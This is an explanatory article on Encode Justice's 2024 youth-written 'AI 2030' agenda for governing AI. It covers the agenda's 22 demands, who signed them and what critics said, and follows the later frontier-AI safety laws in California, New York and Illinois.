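# AI 2030: Encode Justice's youth-written agenda for governing AI by 2030

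## What is AI 2030, and who wrote and signed it?

*AI 2030* is a policy agenda on artificial intelligence that Encode Justice, a youth advocacy organisation from California, released on 16 May 2024. In it, Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) make 22 demands of governments and companies, all to be met by 2030. The demands fall under five themes: trust and human connection, fundamental rights, the economy, autonomous weapons, and cooperation between states. They are unusually varied, ranging from disclosure rules for AI-made political advertising to a weapons treaty and a global authority to police the most dangerous AI capabilities.

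Five people aged 19 to 22 wrote AI 2030. Its signatories include a former president of Ireland, a winner of the Turing Award (the best-known prize in computer science) and the head of a national civil rights coalition in the US. Encode Justice has since shortened its name to Encode.

### From a bail algorithm to AI in general

Sneha Revanur started Encode Justice in San Jose in July 2020, at 15, to fight a ballot measure. Proposition 25 asked California's voters whether to replace cash bail, the money a defendant puts up to go free before trial, with a system in which an algorithm scores the risk of releasing each person. Techstrong reported that supporters saw the measure as a step towards fixing a broken bail system, while opponents warned that it could entrench biases hidden in the software. Revanur had in mind an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a similar tool. She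 told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in an interview reprinted in Encode Justice's *In the News*, that ProPublica had found the tool twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Revanur and her classmates ran phone banks and worked with community groups across the state, and in November voters rejected Proposition 25 by about 13 percentage points. It is hard to say how much the students affected the result. The American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch also opposed the measure, and Encode Justice claims only to have helped defeat it.

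The volunteers stayed together and moved on to facial recognition, school surveillance and disinformation. Revanur wanted students to organize around technology as they already had around climate and guns. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising': Youth activists bring digital rights to forefront* (2021), she said nothing equivalent existed yet. Politico reported 600 members in 2023, and TIME reported 800 that September. By the time of AI 2030, Encode Justice had about 1,000 high school and college students in more than 40 US states and 30 countries, according to EFF (2024), a digital rights group allied with some of the chapters.

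Encode Justice got most of its money from philanthropy. Revanur told Politico in 2023 that the main funder was the Omidyar Network, the organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The *Washington Post* described the network that year as a major backer of Big Tech's opponents in Washington. Encode Justice also listed the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund and several smaller donors.

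The group's view of what made AI dangerous changed in these years, and this shaped much of the agenda. At first, Revanur feared that institutions would hand decisions to software that was not good enough to make them. Then ChatGPT came out during her first year at college. In 2023 she told Politico that her group had been "somewhat skeptical" about the risks of generative AI and was now "pivoting". In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, she said that using chatbots every day had changed her mind, after friends had tried and failed to reason with her, and that no particular argument had persuaded her. She had come to worry that society was underestimating what AI could do.

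Encode Justice kept its old causes when it took up the new one. On 25 October 2023, it joined the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its work on catastrophic risks, in sending congressional leaders a letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. They asked for a federal licensing system that would require developers to demonstrate that an advanced AI system was safe and fair, and that its benefits outweighed its risks, before deploying it. Independent evaluators would look for bias and discrimination as well as for loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. People who work on AI's present harms and people who work on its possible catastrophes often regard each other as a distraction, but the two organisations called choosing between these concerns a "false choice".

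### Drafting and release

Revanur, then 19, wrote AI 2030 with four colleagues, all 22. Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president of political affairs, graduated in computer science that month. Adam Billen was its director of policy, Luke Drago advised it on AI and democracy, and Lysander Mawby was one of its national security advisers.

Gandhi wrote in a Fortune opinion article four days after the release that the drafting took months of research and discussion, with "constant consultation" of civil society leaders, computer scientists and policymakers. He did not name the people consulted. He also did not mention any survey of young people, which is a gap in an agenda written on behalf of a generation. When a reporter asked how the group knew what young people wanted, Revanur cited its classroom workshops, where members ask students how they use AI and how they feel about it.

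Parts of AI 2030 come almost directly from the 2023 letter. Both documents cite reports that users had tricked the AI model GPT-4 into giving bomb-making instructions, and that drug-discovery software could propose tens of thousands of lethal chemicals. Both speak of a "moral imperative" to face existing risks and "future-proof" for later ones. AI 2030 drops the licensing system that the letter was written to call for. Instead, it asks each government for rules that track the training of foundation models, require evaluations of the most advanced systems and make negligent developers liable.

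AI 2030 does not define "foundation model". The term usually means a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that can then be adapted to many tasks, from translation to programming. A "frontier model", the phrase Gandhi used in Fortune, is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. A rule for all foundation models would therefore cover far more developers than a rule for frontier models. Which models count as frontier models also changes over time, and one that qualified in May 2024 is ordinary now.

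Encode Justice timed the release of AI 2030 carefully. By the agenda's count, half of humanity lived in countries holding elections in 2024, and Revanur was about to vote for the first time. "I'm concerned about going to the polls with so much disinformation swirling around," she told the *Washington Post*, in a report that Encode Justice reposted. In the week of the release, Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, and a bipartisan group of senators presented a road map for AI legislation, which Gandhi dismissed as another delay. Governments were due to hold an AI safety summit in Seoul the following week, and Revanur said she wanted young people's concerns on its agenda.

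### Who signed

The political figures included Mary Robinson, the former Irish president who later served as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; Bill de Blasio, a former mayor of New York; and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, whose term ended four days after the release. Several of the scientists were known for warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and publicly criticized it.

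Other signatories were known for their work on AI's current harms. Margaret Mitchell is chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Maya Wiley leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies how automation affects wages. People like Mitchell and Russell had seldom signed the same list of demands, and Encode Justice recognized the value of having both. Revanur (2024) wrote in *We Must Put an End to AI’s Culture of Secrecy* that AI is "rife with factionalism", but "ours is a large and broad team".

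The South China Morning Post reported in *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030* that two people from mainland China had signed within the first week. One was Neil Zhu Xiaohu, founder of the Centre for Safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks). The other was presumably Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose name is on the published list. The authors wanted Chinese support but were wary of the Chinese state. Revanur told the newspaper that policymakers in China were clearly taking AI risk seriously, but that their values might still clash with her group's. Gandhi had written a day earlier that China was using AI for surveillance and social control.

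Tang and Zhu told the South China Morning Post why they signed. Tang liked the "comprehensive approach" and its attention to inclusivity and safety, and hoped to turn a "race to power" into a "race to safety". Zhu saw the goals when friends shared them on social media. He thought young people should be heard and hoped for a safety-first approach over the next few years. Neither mentioned a particular demand.

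Encode Justice and its supporters gave separate figures for individual signatories and for people represented by the organisations that backed the agenda. About a day after the launch, a forum post, also called *AI 2030*, put the individual signatories at over 300. Gandhi wrote that the agenda had the backing of "over 15,000 young people in student organizations", which could easily be mistaken for 15,000 signatures. Revanur said more precisely in TIME that university clubs and youth groups "representing" more than 15,000 people had joined. A club's committee can endorse a document without most of its members reading it. Two of the youth groups that signed, Design It For Us and Voters of Tomorrow, also run their own campaigns. Design It For Us soon published its own AI platform, which its co-chair called "complementary" to AI 2030 in The Up and Up's *First look*.

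*AI 2030* goes further in its opening lines, saying that Encode Justice, with its thousand members, "represents millions of young people across the globe", though nobody had elected it to do so. Young activists disagree with one another about technology. In 2023, during a dispute over child safety bills, an organiser at the digital rights group Fight for the Future told the *Washington Post* that young people's views were not a "monolith". Revanur has since come to a similar view. She told 80,000 Hours that it is "extremely hard and almost impossible" to claim to be the voice of the people on AI, and that her organisation had not been that voice under its earlier set-up either.

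Some better evidence that the public wanted rules of this general kind comes from a poll of US voters by Design It For Us and the liberal think tank Data for Progress, held on 15 and 16 May 2024, just as the agenda came out. Of those polled, 86% agreed that AI companies should publicly explain how they make their tools and what the tools are for, and 67% wanted safety checks and outside testing for products such as Snapchat's chatbot before release. However, the sample covered voters of all ages, and the questions came from a group with a stake in the answers.

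Signing AI 2030 as an individual took little effort. Anyone could fill in a short form, and Encode Justice then offered signers ready-made posts for Instagram and X. The public list includes an elementary school teacher, a data analyst at a travel company and, under "Tomorrow's Leaders", the five authors. Signers endorsed all 22 demands as a single text. Acemoglu's signature is therefore fair evidence that a leading economist of automation found the whole text acceptable, but it is little evidence of his opinion of a ban on autonomous weapons and no evidence of what he would give up to get one.

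So the forum post overstated the case when it described the demands as a list "agreed to by experts from around the world". The signatures do show that people who usually argue about which of AI's dangers deserve attention were willing to publicly support action on all of them. They don't show whether such an alliance could hold when there is an actual bill to consider. Qureshi (2026), who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, suggested to Revanur that broad coalitions end up supporting only what everyone can accept. Revanur conceded that it is a lot easier to rally people with different aims against a common enemy than to get them to support the same thing. AI 2030 attempted the harder task, at a stage when agreeing required almost nothing of the signers.

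### Reception

Press coverage was friendly, and much of it came from the authors themselves. The *Washington Post*'s news report on the day of the launch quotes only Revanur and the document. Gandhi's article in Fortune followed on 20 May and the South China Morning Post's report a day later. On 5 June TIME published the piece on secrecy, an opinion article by Revanur. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which had been making departing employees choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise the company. Towards the end, she presents AI 2030 as her answer to companies that nobody outside can check. The same evening CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2024) ran a segment on the "Youth Movement for Equitable A.I."

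For the news site Semafor, Quach (2024) interviewed Revanur and Billen in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers* and asked which demands were achievable. Billen named labelling AI output and rules for political advertising. Revanur said the global authority would be the hardest, since it would take years and meet "plenty of international pushback". She also announced that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt had signed, and was pleased that support was spreading beyond AI experts.

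Gandhi wrote in Fortune that while drafting AI 2030, its writers often heard that young activists were naive to ask for so much and should settle for incremental changes. He answered that "incrementalism is untenable in the face of exponential timelines." He argued that narrow measures do nothing about frontier models, and he expected that within months or years AI would be able to fake video evidence perfectly or carry out military strikes.

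If one accepts the forecast, that is a reasonable argument for urgency, but a weaker one for a list of 22 demands. A government short of time needs to know what to do first, and the agenda gives almost no indication of this, except that two demands, on free speech and legal redress, use "must" instead of "should". Gandhi's article also mentions a single California bill on the highest-risk AI systems that Encode Justice was co-sponsoring at the time, so in practice the group was already setting priorities.

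The South China Morning Post raised the same difficulty more gently, saying the document's breadth could make achieving all of it "a daunting task". Revanur told the paper that her members had faced "age bias" in how people saw their work. Wong, an outside commentator who knew some of the members, denied that the student movement's goals were overreach and praised the "thoughtful voices" among its leaders. This defence is only partly relevant, because Wong vouched for the people who wrote the document, while the doubt was about whether anyone, of any age, could get all this done in six years.

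AI 2030 seems to have drawn little other independent criticism. Even the charge of naivety is known only from Gandhi, who didn't name the people who made it. He also addressed a general objection to regulating AI, that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves (regulatory capture). He called the concern understandable but said there was no legitimate alternative. He added that the technology moves too fast for traditional regulatory processes to keep up, a claim in tension with an agenda made up largely of laws and treaties.

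## What does AI 2030 ask for?

Most of AI 2030's 22 demands are for governments. Fourteen are for governments alone, five are for companies alone, and three are for "public and private actors".

| Theme | Governments | Companies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and human connection | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Rights and freedoms | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The economic future | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 | 0 | 1 |
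| Cooperation | 4 | 0 | 0 |

AI 2030 uses "must" in only two demands, on free speech (including anonymity) and legal redress, and addresses both to governments. These demands read most like individual rights, which may explain the stronger verb.

AI 2030 doesn't make clear whether companies should meet its five demands voluntarily or be legally required to. Revanur wrote in TIME that her group would not "defer to the judgment or goodwill of CEOs", so she presumably wanted laws. But none of the five demands is for a government to pass one. The closest is a phrase about holding companies responsible for weak safeguards against deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that pass for real).

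### Trust and human connection

AI 2030 warns that people could lose the ability to tell what is real, and that chatbots could replace friends, family and therapists. Its main example is a fake recording that spread in Slovakia two days before the 2023 parliamentary election and seemed to expose a party leader's plan to buy votes. Revanur and colleagues write that nobody could debunk it in time, "and that party lost".

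This suggests that the recording decided the election, which is doubtful. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, note that the party leader, Michal Šimečka, quickly denied that the recording was authentic, although Slovak law restricted media discussion of the election in the last days before the vote. Some commentators found his defeat suspicious because he had led in the exit polls, but the recording can't explain the gap between those polls and the count, since people answer exit polls after voting. De Nadal and Jančárik think that distrustful supporters of the winner, Robert Fico, had avoided the pollsters. To explain the result, they give more weight to years of pro-Russian disinformation and to public distrust than to the recording. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote.

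AI 2030 says governments should require "clear and continuous" disclosure on AI-generated political ads and fund education that teaches people to check whether a voice or video is authentic. It says they must also protect free speech and anonymity, and keep any rules against disinformation "narrowly scoped".

Companies have more to do. The authors want them to:

- find deepfakes and limit their spread, especially if the content is libellous, presents itself as real or is pornography made without the subject's consent;
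- label AI outputs with a well-known symbol, and name the model behind anything that AI has created or significantly altered;
- show users continuously that they are dealing with a machine;
- let users opt out of AI built into a product, such as a chatbot or a content-targeting algorithm;
- give users agency over their personal data and ownership of it, including data for training models or targeting advertisements.

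Finally, governments and companies should both invest heavily in technology to "defend trust and truth".

Billen gave Quach everyday examples. Snapchat had pinned its chatbot to the top of the app with no easy way to opt out, and people searching on Instagram sometimes got Meta's chatbot instead of search results. He also wanted anyone who phones customer service to know whether a machine is answering. Revanur said that companies could make small design changes like these without much effect on their profits. That's plausible for a chatbot button but less so for targeting algorithms, because Billen said in the same interview that pushing whatever gets clicks is the companies' "fundamental profit mechanism".

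On deepfake pornography, AI 2030 makes demands only of companies, not of the people who make or share it, although Encode later helped make sharing such images a crime.

### One video, several demands

The demands on labels, deepfakes and anonymity are easiest to judge together. For example, someone might use AI to make a video of a candidate confessing to a crime and post it anonymously a week before an election.

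The rule on political advertising might not apply to a stranger's unpaid post. AI 2030 does not define advertising, which clearly includes a campaign's paid spot but probably not an unpaid post.

The labelling demand does apply, so the company whose tool made the video should have built in a warning symbol and the name of the model. This is a clever demand because the label identifies the model and leaves the poster anonymous. AI 2030 says outright that companies should label synthetic content so that people don't have to prove they are human. But the label only works if it survives, and the poster could crop it out, film the screen or use a freely available model with the labelling switched off.

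The platform then has to recognise an unlabelled deepfake, and AI 2030 calls today's technology "insufficient". It calls for companies to be held responsible if their safeguards are "easily bypassed", but doesn't specify how easy is too easy, or whether the toolmaker or the platform would be at fault. A platform that fears liability has good reason to remove videos it suspects are fake, including some that are genuine, or to make uploaders identify themselves. Either would weaken the rights that AI 2030 says governments "must" protect.

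Parody makes this harder still. The deepfake demand may not cover a joke video that nobody could mistake for real, but the video would still need a label. California had a similar law that allowed lawsuits over deceptive election deepfakes and exempted satire if its makers labelled it. The satirical site the Babylon Bee and others sued, and a federal judge struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Bloomberg Law reported in *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) that the judge found the law both censored and compelled speech, and that California had less restrictive ways to protect its elections. Another judge has since restricted enforcement of a Montana law on disclosures in deepfake campaign material, according to Ambarian's *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (2026).

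AI 2030 rejects the idea that fighting AI disinformation "necessarily injures individual liberties". It may well be right, since a label added automatically by a tool requires less of the speaker than California's law did. But it leaves the difficult drafting to others.

AI 2030's Slovak example doesn't fit the list well. The International Press Institute reports that Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posted the fake on his own Telegram channel. He wasn't anonymous, and a post on a personal channel isn't obviously an advertisement. The disclosure rule for political advertising, which comes first in the agenda, probably would not have helped, though a label from the voice-cloning tool or prompt action by Telegram might have.

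### Rights and freedoms

The second theme starts with software that helps decide who gets a job, a university place or bail. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British students protested in the streets against an algorithm that predicted exam scores for university admissions and penalised schools in poor areas. In the US, faulty facial recognition led police to wrongly arrest several Black people. AI 2030 adds that even an unbiased system can do harm, for example if police use it mainly in neighbourhoods that they already overpolice.

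AI 2030's main remedy is the impact assessment, a written study of how a system may affect people's rights. It asks governments to make these assessments compulsory and public for all "rights-impacting" systems, alongside independent audits of how developers built each system and how its users apply it. The audits should measure fairness "in both treatment and outcomes" across characteristics such as race, gender and socioeconomic status.

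Fair treatment means, roughly, that a system handles similar people alike, while fair outcomes mean that different groups end up with similar results. The two can conflict, as they did with the British algorithm. It drew on each school's past results, so even though it applied one formula to everyone, it marked down strong pupils at historically weak schools. Fixing the outcome would have meant treating some schools differently. AI 2030 calls for auditors to measure both kinds of fairness, but doesn't say what should happen when a system passes one test and fails the other. Auditors would also need data on people's race and income, which is awkward because the agenda also calls for people to control their own data.

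Assessments should also encourage developers to look for less discriminatory alternatives, "including non-AI alternatives". After release, governments and companies should monitor a system's effects and change or suspend it if there is evidence of harm. Governments should fund research on detecting and reducing bias.

AI 2030's demand for redress would let people go to court or complain to a public agency once a system "is shown" to have violated their rights. This would be difficult to show, because companies would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but nobody would have to tell a job applicant that an algorithm had rejected the application. Public assessments would help a lawyer who already suspected a particular system more than an applicant who didn't know the system existed.

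### The economic future

AI 2030 predicts that AI will widen inequality, hitting low-wage workers and the Global South hardest. It cites an MIT study that attributes to automation over half of the growth in the US wage gap between more and less educated workers since 1980. Most of that period came before modern AI, so the study shows how automation can affect wages but is weaker evidence of what AI will do.

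AI 2030 addresses all three of its economic demands to governments. The first is to redirect research money to AI that will "enhance, not supplant" human abilities, such as tutoring systems and precision medicine. Tutoring is a strange example, since human tutors might well feel supplanted, and AI 2030 raises concerns elsewhere about young people turning to machines instead of people. Governments control only public research money, while companies pay for most of the largest models.

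The second demand is for a global retraining fund, with a focus on the Global South and less educated workers. AI 2030 gives no figure for the fund and doesn't specify who would pay for it. In Fortune, Gandhi cited a McKinsey estimate that automation could displace up to 800 million people by 2030.

The third demand is the most tentative in the agenda. Governments should "be willing to consider" bold ideas, such as a universal basic income or cooperative ownership, if economic conditions "necessitate" them. A government could meet this demand by commissioning a report. AI 2030 doesn't specify a level of unemployment, or any other threshold, that would trigger it.

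### Autonomous weapons

AI 2030 calls on governments to ratify a treaty that bans creating, manufacturing or deploying "fully autonomous, offensive weapon systems that lack meaningful human control". No such treaty existed, so governments would first have to negotiate one. AI 2030 cites the semi-autonomous attack drones used in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and predicts worse to come. It argues that weapons without human oversight can malfunction or be hacked, and that it becomes nearly impossible to say who is responsible when one misfires.

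AI 2030 doesn't define its crucial phrase, "meaningful human control". An officer might choose an area and let a drone pick targets inside it, have a few seconds to approve each name on a list drawn up by software, or watch the whole attack with a stop button and never press it. The officer has some control in each case, and governments disagree about how much is enough. AI 2030 warns that AI is entering every stage of the decision to kill, "not just the final judgment call", but a ban on *fully* autonomous weapons might not restrict AI in most of those stages as long as a person approves the last one.

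The word "offensive" raises a similar problem, because a drone that guards a border can also attack across it. A ban on creating such weapons would also be hard to verify, since a software update may be enough to make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

AI 2030 offers two very different agreements as models. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection body. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework to which states add rules on particular weapons by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. AI 2030 does not state a preference between them or explain how to avoid the weaknesses of either.

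The other weapons demand asks governments and companies to invest in AI for peacekeeping and conflict resolution. It comes without examples or a budget.

### Cooperation between states

The last theme covers the most dangerous uses of AI, including biological weapons, mass persuasion and attacks on infrastructure. It also contains the largest proposals.

AI 2030's most ambitious proposal is a global authority, which Revanur described to Quach as "one of the central calls of the entire statement". The authority would set safety standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and monitor the movement of large-scale computing hardware worldwide. It would have enforcement powers "with multilateral buy-in". AI 2030 also calls for it to protect privacy and information security and to avoid burdening low-risk applications.

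Monitoring hardware makes some sense because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than software. But a developer abroad can rent chips in a data centre without moving them, and anyone can copy a finished model over the internet. Specialised tools, such as the drug-discovery software behind AI 2030's warning about chemical weapons, need far less computing power than a frontier model, so the authority could easily miss them if it looked mainly at hardware.

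AI 2030 doesn't explain what enforcement would involve, or what would happen to a powerful state that refused to join. Drago was hopeful about the US and China, the two states that matter most. He told the South China Morning Post that catastrophic risk was an area "primed for international cooperation" between them.

AI 2030 also asks governments to create a global institute for AI safety, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. It would employ top scientists to make models "more equitable, controllable, and understandable". The comparison is appealing because CERN's member states share the cost of equipment that few could afford alone. But CERN runs its own accelerators, whereas private companies own the most advanced AI models. The institute would have to build rival models or get access to the companies' models, and AI 2030 mentions neither option.

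A third demand is to spread the benefits of AI more evenly, through investment in fields such as healthcare and farming in emerging economies, and to reduce AI's environmental harm. It sets no target for emissions or anything else.

The fourth demand could take effect soonest. Because international agreement takes time, AI 2030 calls on each government to start with its own rules on tracking, evaluation and liability, and singles out the US, China, India, the European Union and the UK. These rules replaced the licensing system in the 2023 letter. Liability would depend on negligence, which is a fairly mild standard. A victim would have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the harm alone could be enough. Judging reasonable care in such a new field requires some agreed practice to compare against, which the evaluations and safety standards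 might eventually provide. Still, Revanur told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the word "liability" itself seemed to be "politically toxic".

AI 2030 sets no threshold for what counts as "most advanced" or "large-scale", although President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already required developers to report training runs above 10^26 computing operations. A fixed number goes out of date, but without one a developer can't tell whether a rule applies. The agenda has no interim dates either, so nobody could say in 2027 whether a government was behind schedule.

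AI 2030 also doesn't call for a pause in AI development. It would let training continue under supervision, and it comes closest to asking for a slowdown when it says governments should focus less on "boundlessly maximizing AI capabilities". In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Encode Justice worked with the institute later that year but didn't adopt this demand.

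### Could companies capture the rules?

An authority that sets central standards would need technical expertise, and much of that expertise is in the companies it would regulate. Those companies could use their influence to weaken the rules, or to make them so expensive to follow that smaller rivals give up. OpenAI's leaders called in 2023 for an international safety body like the one that monitors nuclear energy, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, supported government licences for makers of the largest models, as the NZ Herald reported. The similarity to the global authority AI 2030 proposes doesn't prove anything improper, but it makes concern about the companies' influence reasonable.

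In Fortune, Gandhi contrasted Altman's public appeals for regulation with OpenAI's private efforts to dilute the EU's AI Act. He answered the worry that companies will write the rules by saying there is "no legitimate alternative" to regulation. That answers only people who want no rules at all, because it doesn't explain how to stop companies from writing them. If anything, his OpenAI example strengthens the case for safeguards against company influence.

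AI 2030 includes a few measures that could keep large companies from shaping regulation in their favor. It calls for independent audits, asks governments to use existing antitrust law and discourages heavy burdens on low-risk applications. It also leaves out the licensing system in the 2023 letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, which would have been an obvious barrier to new companies. But it does not repeat that letter's request that industry voices "not dominate the conversation", and it has no rules on who would staff the global authority, who would pay the auditors or how companies should disclose their lobbying.

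Revanur later told 80,000 Hours that it had been "incredibly effective" to take something a couple of labs already do voluntarily and turn it into law. Such a law binds their competitors and stops the labs from quietly dropping the practice. It also makes the leading companies' existing habits the starting point for regulation.

### Present and future harms

AI 2030 bases its case for dealing with present and future harms together on the "moral imperative" carried over from the 2023 letter. Revanur had explained the link between these harms in The Ink's *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"* (2024). She said AI amplifies old problems such as political lying but also creates threats that were previously beyond human capabilities.

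Having a duty to address both present and future dangers from AI doesn't mean governments can do both well. The 2023 letter made the stronger argument that AI governance is "not zero-sum", because the same regulation can reduce both. Three weeks before AI 2030 came out, *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) also urged regulators to address both.

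Yet the agenda mostly treats the two separately. Its impact assessments are for systems that affect people's rights, while its tracking and evaluation rules are for foundation models. Testing whether a frontier model can help with bioweapons will not show whether a hiring tool is biased. The clearest overlap is the global institute, which would study fairness alongside alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and interpretability (understanding how they work inside). A regulator with a small staff would still have to decide which set of rules to enforce first.

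Critics of the 2023 pause letter made a related complaint, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount, that it gave speculative risks too much attention and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract ordinary readers from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about present harms. In one experiment, those who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect was of borderline statistical significance and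 did not appear in a larger follow-up.

This is good news for an agenda that asks the public to care about many issues at once. Legislatures and funders may still have to choose among them, because time and money are limited in a way that worry isn't. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, objects to the alliance itself. He argues that people who care about AI's real-world harms should resist the broad label of "AI safety", because adopting it risks building a bureaucracy that supports the endless taking of people's data. AI 2030 does challenge that practice by demanding that users own their personal data, but it addresses this demand only to companies and doesn't ask governments to enforce it.

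## Which demands has Encode worked on since?

Three weeks after releasing AI 2030, Revanur told Quach that the agenda was also "a to-do list for us by 2030", which her group would pursue in the US and internationally. Encode has since worked on only a small part of the list, almost entirely in the US. It has focused mostly on the demand for domestic rules on tracking, evaluation and liability.

### California's first attempt

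This work was already under way when AI 2030 came out. Encode Justice was one of three sponsors of a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California lets outside groups formally sponsor a bill, which gives them a place in the negotiations over its text.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers passed that August, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million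 of damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, required a yearly outside audit from 2026, and given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

SB 1047 came close to what AI 2030 asks for. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, which is a form of tracking. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care", the same negligence standard as in the agenda. The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

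Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to regulating models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. His point about smaller models is a good one and applies equally to AI 2030's demand on foundation models, but it is a reason to add rules for small models, not to leave large ones without any. Newsom also wanted the law to consider whether a system makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, much of which AI 2030 covers in its separate demand for impact assessments.

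*Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians*, a Guardian opinion article that Encode reposted, attributed the veto to industry pressure instead. Google, Meta and OpenAI had resisted the bill, and eight California Democrats in Congress had asked for a veto. The article cited several polls in favour of SB 1047. Groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or run them, but 62% of Californians still supported it in a poll that an opponent had helped design.

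### SB 53 and the laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. Encode sponsored it with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, and Newsom signed it that September.

SB 53 relies on disclosure. A company with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The state doesn't set a standard for the framework. All developers of frontier models must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

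The bill briefly included third-party audits. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Legislators had dropped the audits by September. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists them among many provisions that legislators removed or narrowed to satisfy opponents. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that must publish a framework. The July version required developers to report any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the September version required a report only if the theft led to death or injury.

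Similarly, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed unreasonable risks, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite. The new text dropped the ban and copied many passages directly from SB 53, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) describe in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*. Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

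The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with a new state office, disclose their main owners and pay for the office's work.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for audits in California and New York without success. Illinois adopted them in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The state's House had passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators had opposed it. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee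 may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the report.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
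| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois audits check only whether a company has met the law's disclosure rules and followed its own framework. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, explained that a company could do everything it had promised, and the auditor could confirm this, while the model was still too risky to release. TechNet, an industry group, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Although Wisor wanted more from the auditors and TechNet wanted less, a government safety standard would partly address both concerns.

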